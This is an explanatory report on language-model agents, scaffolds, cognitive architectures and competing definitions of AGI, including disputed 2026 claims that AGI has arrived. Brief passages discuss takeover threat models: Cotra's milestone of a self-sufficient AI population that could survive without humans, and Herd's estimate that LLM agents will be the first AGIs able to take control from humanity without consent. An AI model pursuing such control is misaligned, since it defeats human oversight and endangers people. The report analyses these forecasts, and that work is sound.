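# Whether language-model agents will reach full AGI, and how full AGI differs from competent autonomous AGI

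## Language models, agents and cognitive architectures

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. On its own, it only takes in text and produces more text. Most advanced AI systems in 2026 add software that gives the model tools to act with, files to keep notes in and a goal to work towards. Engineers call this combination a language-model agent. Some researchers expect this design to lead to full artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with all the general cognitive abilities that people have, while others think AGI needs a different kind of machine. Much of the disagreement is about what the model itself does and what the surrounding software does.

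### What a language model is

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, write this probability as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), where wᵢ is the next token and w₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it. After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" get some probability. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

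The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. A large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Any other information the model uses has to fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. The model retains nothing after the call ends, so it can draw on yesterday's work on a problem only if another program saved the text and puts it back in the window.

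Larger context windows only partly help. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that relates every token to every other, so n tokens produce n² pairs. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that recall becomes less accurate as the window fills. It describes this effect in all models, though some degrade more gently than others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training a language model. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model broad knowledge and a sense of how ideas relate. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing text but not at much else.

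Reinforcement learning then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. The model produces outputs, and training makes rewarded ones more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Developers call training with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

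Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same survey gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and answered "coffee". One riddle is weak evidence, but the survey also found more broadly that progress during 2025 came increasingly from this kind of training, done after pretraining, and from extra computing at the time of use. Earlier gains had come mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

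### An agent fixes a bug

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a developer asks an agent to find and fix the bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would run for a task like this.

The process starts with the scaffold, which is ordinary code that OpenAI calls a "harness". The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may change, and the developer's request, which sets the goal. It then sends the prompt to the model.

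The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it starts with the planning tool and writes a plan to reproduce the double charge, find where it arises, fix it and run the tests. Next it requests a command that searches the code for every place that computes tax. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again with the longer prompt. The output lists two files. The model requests their contents, which show one function adding tax before the discount and another adding it after. It requests an edit, then a test run. One test fails, the scaffold appends the error message, and the model proposes a different edit.

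Every round lengthens the prompt, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model may therefore also output a request to save a note, such as "double tax fixed at checkout, refunds not checked yet", which the scaffold writes to a file outside the context window. In an example from Anthropic, Claude played Pokémon over thousands of game steps and kept a running tally of how long it had trained one creature and how many levels the creature still had to gain. After each context reset, the agent read its notes and continued.

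When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold triggers compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. The summary can omit a detail that the agent later needs.

The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request, such as "I fixed the double charge and added a test." The basic loop has no other check on whether the job is done. The model makes every judgement in this example, including the plan, the wording of the note and the decision to stop. The scaffold carries out the requests, stores the results and controls what text the model gets on each call.

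### Cognitive architectures, from Soar to CoALA

Researchers were building agents around memories and a repeating decision cycle decades before language models could be used this way. They wrote the agents' knowledge as productions, rules that pair a condition with an action. In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. A cognitive architecture is the set of memories, data formats and processes that applies such knowledge and stays the same whatever the task.

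Soar and ACT-R are two of the best-known cognitive architectures. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) shows how much they share. In both, working memory holds the current situation and goals, procedural memory holds the rules for acting, and declarative memory holds facts and past experiences. On each cycle, the architecture selects one action whose conditions match working memory. The action changes working memory or starts a movement or memory search, which sets up the next cycle. In models of human behaviour, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither system has a separate module for planning or language, so planning has to result from long sequences of these cycles.

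ACT-R exists chiefly to model people, so it limits working memory to a few small buffers and gives each stored fact an activation score. The score rises with recent and frequent use and affects how quickly the system can retrieve the fact. Soar exists chiefly to build capable agents, and its working memory has no fixed limit. When Soar gets stuck, for example because two actions tie, it registers an impasse and opens a subproblem to resolve it. While still working on the task, it compiles the answer into a new rule, so the same impasse need not stop it again.

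These systems nevertheless lost ground in AI because, as Sumers and colleagues explain, they worked only in domains that could be described in formal logic, and they needed many hand-written rules. A language model removes both obstacles. It accepts any text, and it can stand in for the rules because "given this prompt, continue like this" is a kind of production. The model assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible continuations, whereas a rule-writer would have listed a few. It is also harder to inspect, because a person can't read a billion weights the way they can read a rule.

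If a language model resembles a set of productions, the cognitive architectures built around productions might suit language models too. "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" (Sumers et al., 2023) proposes a framework based on this idea, called CoALA, which sorts an agent's information into four kinds of memory.

| Memory | What it holds | In the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Whatever is in use for the current decision | The request, the plan, the latest test output |
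| Episodic | Records of earlier experience | The log of last week's session on the same code |
| Semantic | Facts about the world and the agent itself | Project documentation, a note that two functions compute tax |
| Procedural | Knowledge of how to act | The model's weights, the scaffold's code, scripts saved for reuse |

Working memory here is wider than the context window. It persists between calls, and each prompt draws on part of it.

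CoALA's decision cycle has a planning stage and an execution stage. In planning, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one, retrieving memories and reasoning as needed. In execution, it either acts on the outside world or writes to long-term memory, and then the cycle repeats. Writing to procedural memory is riskier than other memory writes because changing the agent's own code can introduce bugs or undermine what its designers intended.

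The agents of 2023 filled in only parts of this scheme. Sumers and colleagues mapped five of them onto it. Only Tree of Thoughts proposed, evaluated and selected actions, and it had no long-term memory. Voyager, which played Minecraft, kept a library of skills as code but had no episodic or semantic memory.

### What current agents took over

A more recent paper, Fan and Lan's *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), compares ten historical architectures with eight families of general agent software and forty-two specialised systems, as of July 2026. Fan and Lan are much stricter about labels, asking whether a modern "memory" or "planner" works the way the old one did. Their five-level scale runs from a mere resemblance of ideas to a control mechanism that changes with experience.

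According to the paper, modern agents have most of the basic parts: stored state, tools, execution loops, saved checkpoints and memory operations. Specialised systems also learn what to remember, how to recover from errors and which skills to reuse. For nine of the ten old architectures, at least one modern system has a working version of a central control mechanism. That count uses the best modern example found for each architecture, so it is only weak evidence about the typical agent in use.

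No modern system in the review joins these mechanisms together the way the old architectures did. The clearest example is how Soar handles an impasse. It recognises the type of failure, solves it in a protected side-problem and turns the solution into a rule with exact conditions for reuse. PALADIN sorts tool errors by type and picks a recovery for each, Shepherd can rewind a run and branch off from an earlier point, and Reflexion carries lessons from a failed attempt into the next one, but no system in the review does everything Soar does here. The bug-fixing agent's note about refunds shows why this could matter. The note helps only if a later call retrieves it and the model interprets it correctly, whereas a Soar rule becomes available whenever its conditions match.

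Fan and Lan found a similar gap in how agents hold on to goals. In the older belief-desire-intention designs, an agent kept an intention until a stated condition for dropping it was met. In their review, they found modern versions of this mechanism in particular domains but no general one.

Fan and Lan found that most similarities between LLM agents and earlier cognitive architectures were cases of convergence, in which engineers arrived at similar solutions without any documented borrowing. *Architectural Precedents for General Agents using Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds design patterns from earlier architectures recurring in LLM systems, and uses them to predict what today's agents lack. Fan and Lan call their scores provisional because a single coder assigned them. They also leave open whether the missing connections would improve agents, and propose experiments to find out.

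### From AutoGPT to thin scaffolds

The term "language model cognitive architecture", or LMCA, predates CoALA by some months. Seth Herd, who had spent about two decades studying how the brain directs its own thinking, used it in an essay of 18 April 2023. AutoGPT, a script that drew wide attention that spring, asked GPT-4 to split a user's goal into subgoals, prompted it to act on each one, and then prompted it again to judge whether the subgoal was complete. It often got stuck in loops, but Herd saw in it the beginnings of a mind built around a language model, with added parts to supply what the model lacked. He thought such systems were a likely route to the first AGIs. In *Language model cognitive architecture*, a LessWrong forum entry he last edited in September 2024, Herd gives "language model agent" as a synonym. That name emphasizes the pursuit of goals, while "cognitive architecture"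 emphasizes how much the additions change what the model can do.

In 2023 people wrote most of those additions by hand. A typical prompt chain made the model answer a question, criticise its answer and then answer again, in an order the programmer had fixed. Since then developers have trained much of this behaviour into the model. A reasoning model checks its own work without a script to trigger each check, and in Codex planning is one of the tools the model may call. Anthropic now defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" and observes that smarter models need less prescriptive engineering. It also offers compaction, the clearing of old tool results and note-taking through its API, so developers no longer have to build these memory functions themselves.

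These are companies describing their own products, but Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect its scaffold. "Thin" here means that the scaffold contains little reasoning about the task, though it still does a lot to manage permissions and the context window. One change in Codex doesn't fit the early picture of agents that keep their thoughts in plain English. Codex once compacted a conversation into a written summary, and Bolin reports that it now also carries forward an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation.

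Since AutoGPT, more of the architecture of language-model agents is in the weights and less is in the script, but the agents still consist of a trained language model, memory stored outside it and a loop that connects the two. As developers improve the model and the software around it, will these agents reach full AGI, including a person's ability to learn a new field on the job, or will that take something else?

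## General capability and autonomous competence as separate things

Whether language-model agents will reach AGI depends partly on what AGI means. The agent that fixed the sales-tax bug knew enough about code and tax to find the fault, and it kept working until the test passed without anyone directing each step. These are two different strengths. General capability is the breadth and level of cognitive tasks a system can do, however much help or direction it gets. Autonomous competence is the ability to complete long, open-ended work well without close human direction.

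An AI system can have high general capability and little autonomous competence, or the reverse. For example, a model might be able to explain every clause of a building contract but still do badly at managing the construction by email for a year. Some definitions of AGI cover only knowledge and reasoning, while others also require the ability to work alone, and people rarely say which they mean.

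### What the main definitions measure

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI among computer scientists in the early 2000s, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This defines general capability, but loosely, because it doesn't specify which people or which tasks. Legg later helped write a tighter definition at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates a system's performance and generality separately and gives autonomy its own scale.

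Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. On English writing, for instance, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

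Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. A chess program that beats every human is Superhuman but narrow. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI. It wrote short essays at the Competent level, but its mathematics and factual accuracy were below that level.

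The autonomy scale describes how people and the system share the work. Its six levels run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but designers still choose among them. An Expert AGI would still be an Expert AGI if the company that owned it only let it answer questions.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system that needs constant direction doesn't qualify, however much it knows. This definition covers both capability and autonomy, but it measures capability only through work that people pay for and doesn't explicitly require the ability to learn. Morris and colleagues place its threshold near their Exceptional level. They also object that economic definitions seem to require deployment,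 so that a licensing law could stop a system from counting as AGI without changing the system.

Mustafa Suleyman's proposal for "artificial capable intelligence" emphasizes autonomous competence even more. An AI would get $100,000 and have several months to turn it into $1 million. Murray Shanahan's definition emphasizes learning instead, describing an AGI as able to learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human.

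*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure capability alone. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It tests for this in ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth ten points, and an AI needs all 100 to be an AGI.

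| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's mental states | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
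| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, reasoning about and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

None of the ten domains tests whether an AI can finish a month's work by itself. Planning appears under reasoning, but only as devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomous work out deliberately. They give separate names to an AI that can keep itself running indefinitely ("self-sustaining"), one that can do all of AI research without people ("recursive") and one that makes human labour obsolete ("replacement"), and they note that some strategically important kinds of AI could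 arrive before or after AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a test because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

Seth Herd, who coined the term "language model cognitive architecture", defines AGI in his 2024 essay *Real AGI* as "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning", which he also calls "full AGI". Reflection means thinking about one's own thinking. Learning means learning continuously from experience. Herd counts at least four kinds of such learning in people: working memory, memory for particular episodes, gradual changes to knowledge and habits, and learning from reward. He credited the language-model agents of the time with "one and a fraction" of these.

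Herd includes all of this because he argues that full generality implies it. People can think about any topic with some success, including topics new to them, so a fully general system must be able to learn as it goes. To learn well it must find useful information, which "almost requires" pursuing goals on its own. This last step is the weakest part of his argument, because a system could learn a new field from material that people chose for it, as a student does with a set syllabus, without ever taking the initiative.

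### Two misleading terms

*Levels of AGI* defines "competent" as a performance percentile, which doesn't measure whether a system can do a job unsupervised. Its examples of "Competent Narrow AI" include Siri and other smart speakers. In ordinary speech, calling a builder competent means that they turn up, deal with unexpected problems and finish the house.

"Competent autonomous AGI" isn't a standard term, and none of the definitions above uses it. Here it means a broadly capable AI that reliably runs long projects on its own, even if it lacks some human cognitive abilities. This uses "AGI" in the ordinary sense, since such a system would not count as AGI under the stricter definitions.

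The term "full AGI" can also mislead. Herd's definition includes autonomy, so when he predicts full AGI he is predicting both general capability and autonomous competence. In this report, full AGI means an AI with all the general cognitive abilities people have, including the ability to learn new fields as it works. How dependable such an AI would be on a long job is a separate question, as it is with people.

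### Four test cases

Four invented cases show where the definitions disagree.

| Case | Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues | Herd's real AGI | Competent autonomous AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers any expert question, cannot run a project | Yes, if it can also learn new skills | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Runs a software business, cannot learn an unfamiliar trade | No | Not by itself | No, though the tests might miss it | No | Yes |
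| Capable amnesiac | Unclear | Yes, if notes are enough | No, 90% at most | No | Yes, if notes are enough |
| General but unreliable person | Depends on average performance | No | Possibly | Yes | No |

A model might be able to answer anything a tax lawyer or an oncologist could, but lose track of any job that lasts a week. People could give it their work in pieces and get expert results on each piece. Morris and colleagues would count this model as AGI if it could also learn new skills, since their ratings leave out autonomy. To pass the ten-domain test, it would still need full marks for hearing, vision, speed and memory, abilities that a question-answering model may lack. The charter and Herd's definition both exclude it because it lacks autonomy.

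Suppose an agent writes, sells and supports a scheduling app, pays the bills and makes a profit, without supervision. Its owner moves it to marine insurance, which its training barely covered, and after six months of practice it is no better than on the first day. This agent is the clearest case of a competent autonomous AGI that falls short of full AGI. Morris and colleagues would not count it as full AGI because they call learning new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. It also lacks the versatility of a well-educated adult. However, the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use for memory storage are fairly small, such as recalling a story or carrying out a procedure on cue, and an agent could pass them without being able to master insurance.

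One such agent doesn't qualify under the charter's definition, because one software business is a small part of the economy. But the definition covers "systems" in the plural. A company could train a separate agent for each of a thousand trades, and together they might qualify by outperforming people at most paid work, even if none of them learned anything on the job.

The amnesiac is the case closest to current technology. It is excellent at everything within a session but remembers nothing afterwards and relies on a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90% and call it "functionally impaired". They regard long context windows as a workaround that hides the missing memory and breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. For Morris and colleagues, the verdict depends on whether a skill counts as learned if the system loses it when the session ends.

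Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that the scoring understates the problem. With equal weights, a system that cannot retain anything loses ten points, the same as for being slow, and he doubts that such a system is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the use of a plain average. The arithmetic mean of nine scores of 100 and one of 0 is 90, while the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0. However, a geometric mean would also give 0 to both GPT-4 and GPT-5, hiding all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the ten scores as well as the total, which seems better.

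The last case is a person who has run a kitchen, taught herself bookkeeping and learned Portuguese in a year, but who abandons half of what she starts. Nobody would deny that she has general intelligence. She has every capacity on Herd's list, and he doesn't require a particular success rate. She doesn't meet the charter's standard, but no individual human does, because nobody outperforms people in general at most kinds of work.

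It is less clear how Morris and colleagues would classify her. They grant that people perform inconsistently and are still generally intelligent. Yet when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGIs, Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code but isn't reliably correct does not perform well enough. The two remarks are consistent if errors simply lower a system's percentile, which would put her somewhere near the borderline.

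### The claims of 2026

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which four academics at the University of California, San Diego, answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they hold that existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once people clear up certain confusions, compare fairly and stop favouring human ways of thinking. A university article by Erika Johnson presents the comment as an answer to Alan Turing's 1950 question of whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation.

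That is a claim about general capability, and it rests on how the systems behave. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of mechanism, so their definition isn't affected by the common objection that a language model gets its answers by a different process from a human mind. But conversation is a poor test of the abilities that the amnesiac and the model that can't run a project lack, because both could pass Turing's test in an afternoon.

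Later that month a forum post called *AGI is Here* made a similar claim for two newly released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It used four criteria: thinking, planning, achieving goals and being flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. The last criterion doesn't require success. The post concedes that the models lack continual learning and calls them "minimum viable AGI". Some commenters argued about what "AGI" means. Others disputed the post's factual claims, including one who thought the models' competence fell off steeply outside programming.

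The next claims came when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, went further and said that AGI had arrived.

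AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Brockman's company defines AGI in its charter, and he could have argued that Astra met that definition.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. It consists of ten varied tasks, and they would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. His own definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, includes "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which is part of what autonomous competence requires.

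The AGI Society, which supports a conference and a journal on AGI, assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For some of the oldest tests, it could only cite results from earlier GPT models. It found that there was no generally accepted empirical test for AGI and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed components of intelligence. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but a stronger internal model produced it, and Astra only formalised and checked the proof.

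### How much of the dispute is about definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests a stylised version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under the approach of *Levels of AGI*, the ten-domain test and the view of intelligence as efficient learning of new skills. Under the economic family, it couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The exercise shows that changing the definition is enough to reverse the answer. It can't settle anything about Astra, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

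In September, Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he still thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman at a narrow task and an early language model could be general without being very bright. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas could agree with Bach about how much training data the models used and still hold his view, because his definition of AGI doesn't require efficiency.

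People also disagreed about facts, mostly about whether Astra's test results would hold up in ordinary work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes several of these disputes. Two Stanford researchers objected that OpenAI changed some published figures after the launch, at one point cutting Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0% and then restoring it. In results cited by Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Astra no higher overall than OpenAI's previous model and ranked it lower on workplace tasks drawn from 44 occupations. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra's score depended heavily on the scaffold, and the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

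OpenAI's own figures suggest a gap between general capability and autonomous competence. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business workflows of many steps across several applications. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the test designers choose how hard to make each test. Still, which score people cite in discussing AGI will depend on whether they use the term to mean general capability or the ability to run an office.

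So the September dispute was mostly about definitions. Brockman and Huang set no standard, so no measurement could have proved them wrong. Evidence can answer the underlying factual questions about reliability on long tasks and learning from experience, which matter for almost every definition of AGI except the most permissive.

### Claims since October

In November Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, described trying a newer Anthropic model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. Unusually, he first defined AGI, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He judged that the model "almost" met this definition, and called it "Jagged AGI" because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

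In one of his tests, which resembles the software-business case, Mollick told the model to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before launch, partly because he feared the business would give customers poor value for their money. He guessed that a few hours of human work a week would supply what was missing. He concluded that if AGI means consistently running a business independently, it is probably not here yet.

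Elon Musk made a larger claim on 22 November, that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that two days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Even if correct, the proof shows extraordinary ability in only one domain, and mathematics can earn at most ten points on the ten-domain test.

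Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and critic of language models, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. This would not matter under most of the definitions above, because they leave out physical tasks. His other point, that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, is harder to dismiss because it concerns how quickly people learn a new skill, which several of those definitions include.

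### Cotra's proposal for a clearer milestone

In January, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, answered Dean Ball's suggestion that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed. The model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, for example, and AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she thought the term "AGI" was too vague to be worth arguing over, and she proposed forecasting something else.

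Cotra's milestone is a completely self-sufficient AI population. If every human died tomorrow, these AIs, together with their chips, robots, factories and power plants, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. At first they would have to repair the power supply to avoid shutting down. Later they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and put up new buildings to house the chips. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

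The milestone helps Cotra judge whether AI could take over the world, because AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down too. It also exposes disagreements that people can miss when they use the term AGI. Cotra expects that many people who believe AGI is already here would find her forecast crazy.

Cotra's test depends on deployment, which Morris and colleagues wanted to keep out of any definition. AIs might be able to run a power plant while people still ran it. Cotra accepts this and bets that the companies involved would automate within a couple of years of being able to. A more practical problem is that the milestone comes very late. An AI that could run most office projects unaided would change a great deal long before robots could rebuild a chip factory, but it would not pass Cotra's test.

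One commenter on *AGI is Here* suggested nearer thresholds, including AI that can do the work of a junior remote worker and AI that a leading lab would employ as a junior AI researcher. An employer could test either by giving the AI the job.

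## The view that language-model systems will reach full AGI

Some researchers and forecasters think language-model systems will become full AGI without anyone inventing a fundamentally different kind of machine, but they disagree about how. Seth Herd expects developers to add the abilities that language models lack, such as memory of past experiences. Others expect more training to produce most of those abilities, so that nobody has to design a separate part for each one.

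### Herd's argument for adding what is missing

Herd starts from his research on how different parts of the brain combine to produce complex thought. When someone is deciding whether to cross a rickety bridge, one brain system recalls earlier bridges and what happened on them. Another keeps attention on the decision and picks a way to approach it, and a third estimates reward and risk. Herd thinks human intelligence comes from systems like these working together, and that an AI could become fully general in a similar way.

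He also thinks language models already provide the hardest part, a general ability to understand and reason about almost anything people can put into words. They lack episodic memory, continual learning and most of executive function. Executive function is psychologists' term for the ways the brain directs its own thinking, such as holding on to a goal or noticing that an approach isn't working. With an ordinary chatbot, the user does this job. The user has the goal, writes the prompt, judges the answer and tries again if it isn't good enough.

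Herd's most contentious premise is that developers can add each missing ability with modest effort. For executive function, a programmer can write a script that prompts the model to check whether it has finished the current step or whether its recent actions look repetitive. For episodic memory, software can save a text record of each step, find the records closest in meaning to the present situation and paste them into the prompt. For continual learning, developers could keep adjusting the model's weights with examples and user feedback from its everyday work. Each addition is small because the model does the difficult part, such as interpreting the old records.

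Herd also argues that the additions make each other more useful. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush from an online shop. With memory alone, it might retrieve every past episode that mentions a hairbrush. If a script first prompts the model to identify which part of the task failed, and the model picks the checkout page, the agent can look up earlier orders from similar websites instead.

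This synergy claim is testable. Researchers could run the same agent with neither addition, with memory only (M), with executive function only (E) and with both, and compare the success rates P:

synergy = P(both) − P(M) − P(E) + P(neither)

If the agent succeeded 20% of the time with neither memory nor executive function, 30% with memory alone, 35% with executive function alone and 60% with both, the synergy would be 15 percentage points. Herd supports the claim with examples and with the way human abilities interact, but offers no such measurements. Fan and Lan's review of current agents doesn't settle the question either.

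Herd uses the same combination to answer a common worry about long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). But people aren't close to perfect at each step either; they notice their mistakes and fix them. An agent that repaired nine out of ten of its errors would have an effective error rate of 0.1% per step and would finish about 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can recognise them, but current models often fail to recognise their errors.

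His last premise is that improving a scaffold costs far less than training a large model, so individuals and small companies can work on it, not just the big laboratories, and that almost any business could use a better agent.

Around the start of 2025, Herd expected these additions to produce what he calls real AGI within five years, and perhaps sooner. He did not expect it to be very competent at first. Without breakthroughs in memory and learning, it might need up to three more years to start doing substantial work, and would then move slowly towards doing 95% of remote jobs as it learned new skills. So he expected AI with all the general abilities of a person to arrive before AI that companies can rely on to run long projects.

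### What the 60% refers to

Herd (2025), in *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, put the chance that they will at "maybe around 60%". By "takeover-capable" he means able to take control from humanity without its consent. He gave the number to explain why safety researchers should pay more attention to language-model agents, and showed no calculation for it.

The estimate is about which kind of system reaches full AGI first, not when it will happen. Herd includes any agent whose model had substantial training on human language, whether it has a lot of scaffolding or a little, and even if the model also handles images. An agent that got all its abilities from training, without added modules, would qualify too.

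In reply, Caleb Biddulph asked what an alternative would look like, and considered two systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof works entirely on formal mathematics, but its developers started from a language model. SIMA learned mainly from video, but still had to understand instructions in ordinary language. Herd answered that he had in mind both some new approach that doesn't rely on text and language models that stay passive, working one step at a time at a person's direction. Part of his remaining 40% therefore covers futures in which language models do the thinking but don't act as agents. His estimate of the chance that language models will be involved in the first such AGI is probably higher than 60%.

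### The trouble with joining parts together

People who have connected large pieces of software are likely to doubt that "modest effort" will be enough. A piece that works well alone can fail when another piece sends it something unexpected, a problem engineers call "integration hell". One commenter on *Real AGI* thought that integrating all these abilities would be much harder than building the language model had been.

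Herd worked on two major projects to connect the components of cognitive architectures, and he agrees that it was "a nightmare". But he thinks language models make this easier, because they are intelligent enough to control the other components and interpret their output. For example, a language model can usually work out what a date means when a memory module returns it in the wrong format, an error that would have stopped an older system.

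Connecting parts has also become easier because developers no longer need to design a special data format for each connection. Sumers and colleagues observe that building an agent around a language model makes text its internal format almost by default, which simplifies the memory modules. *MAPLE* (2026), a design with separate parts for memory, learning and personalisation, takes advantage of this. Its learning part extracts patterns from past interactions without changing the model's weights.

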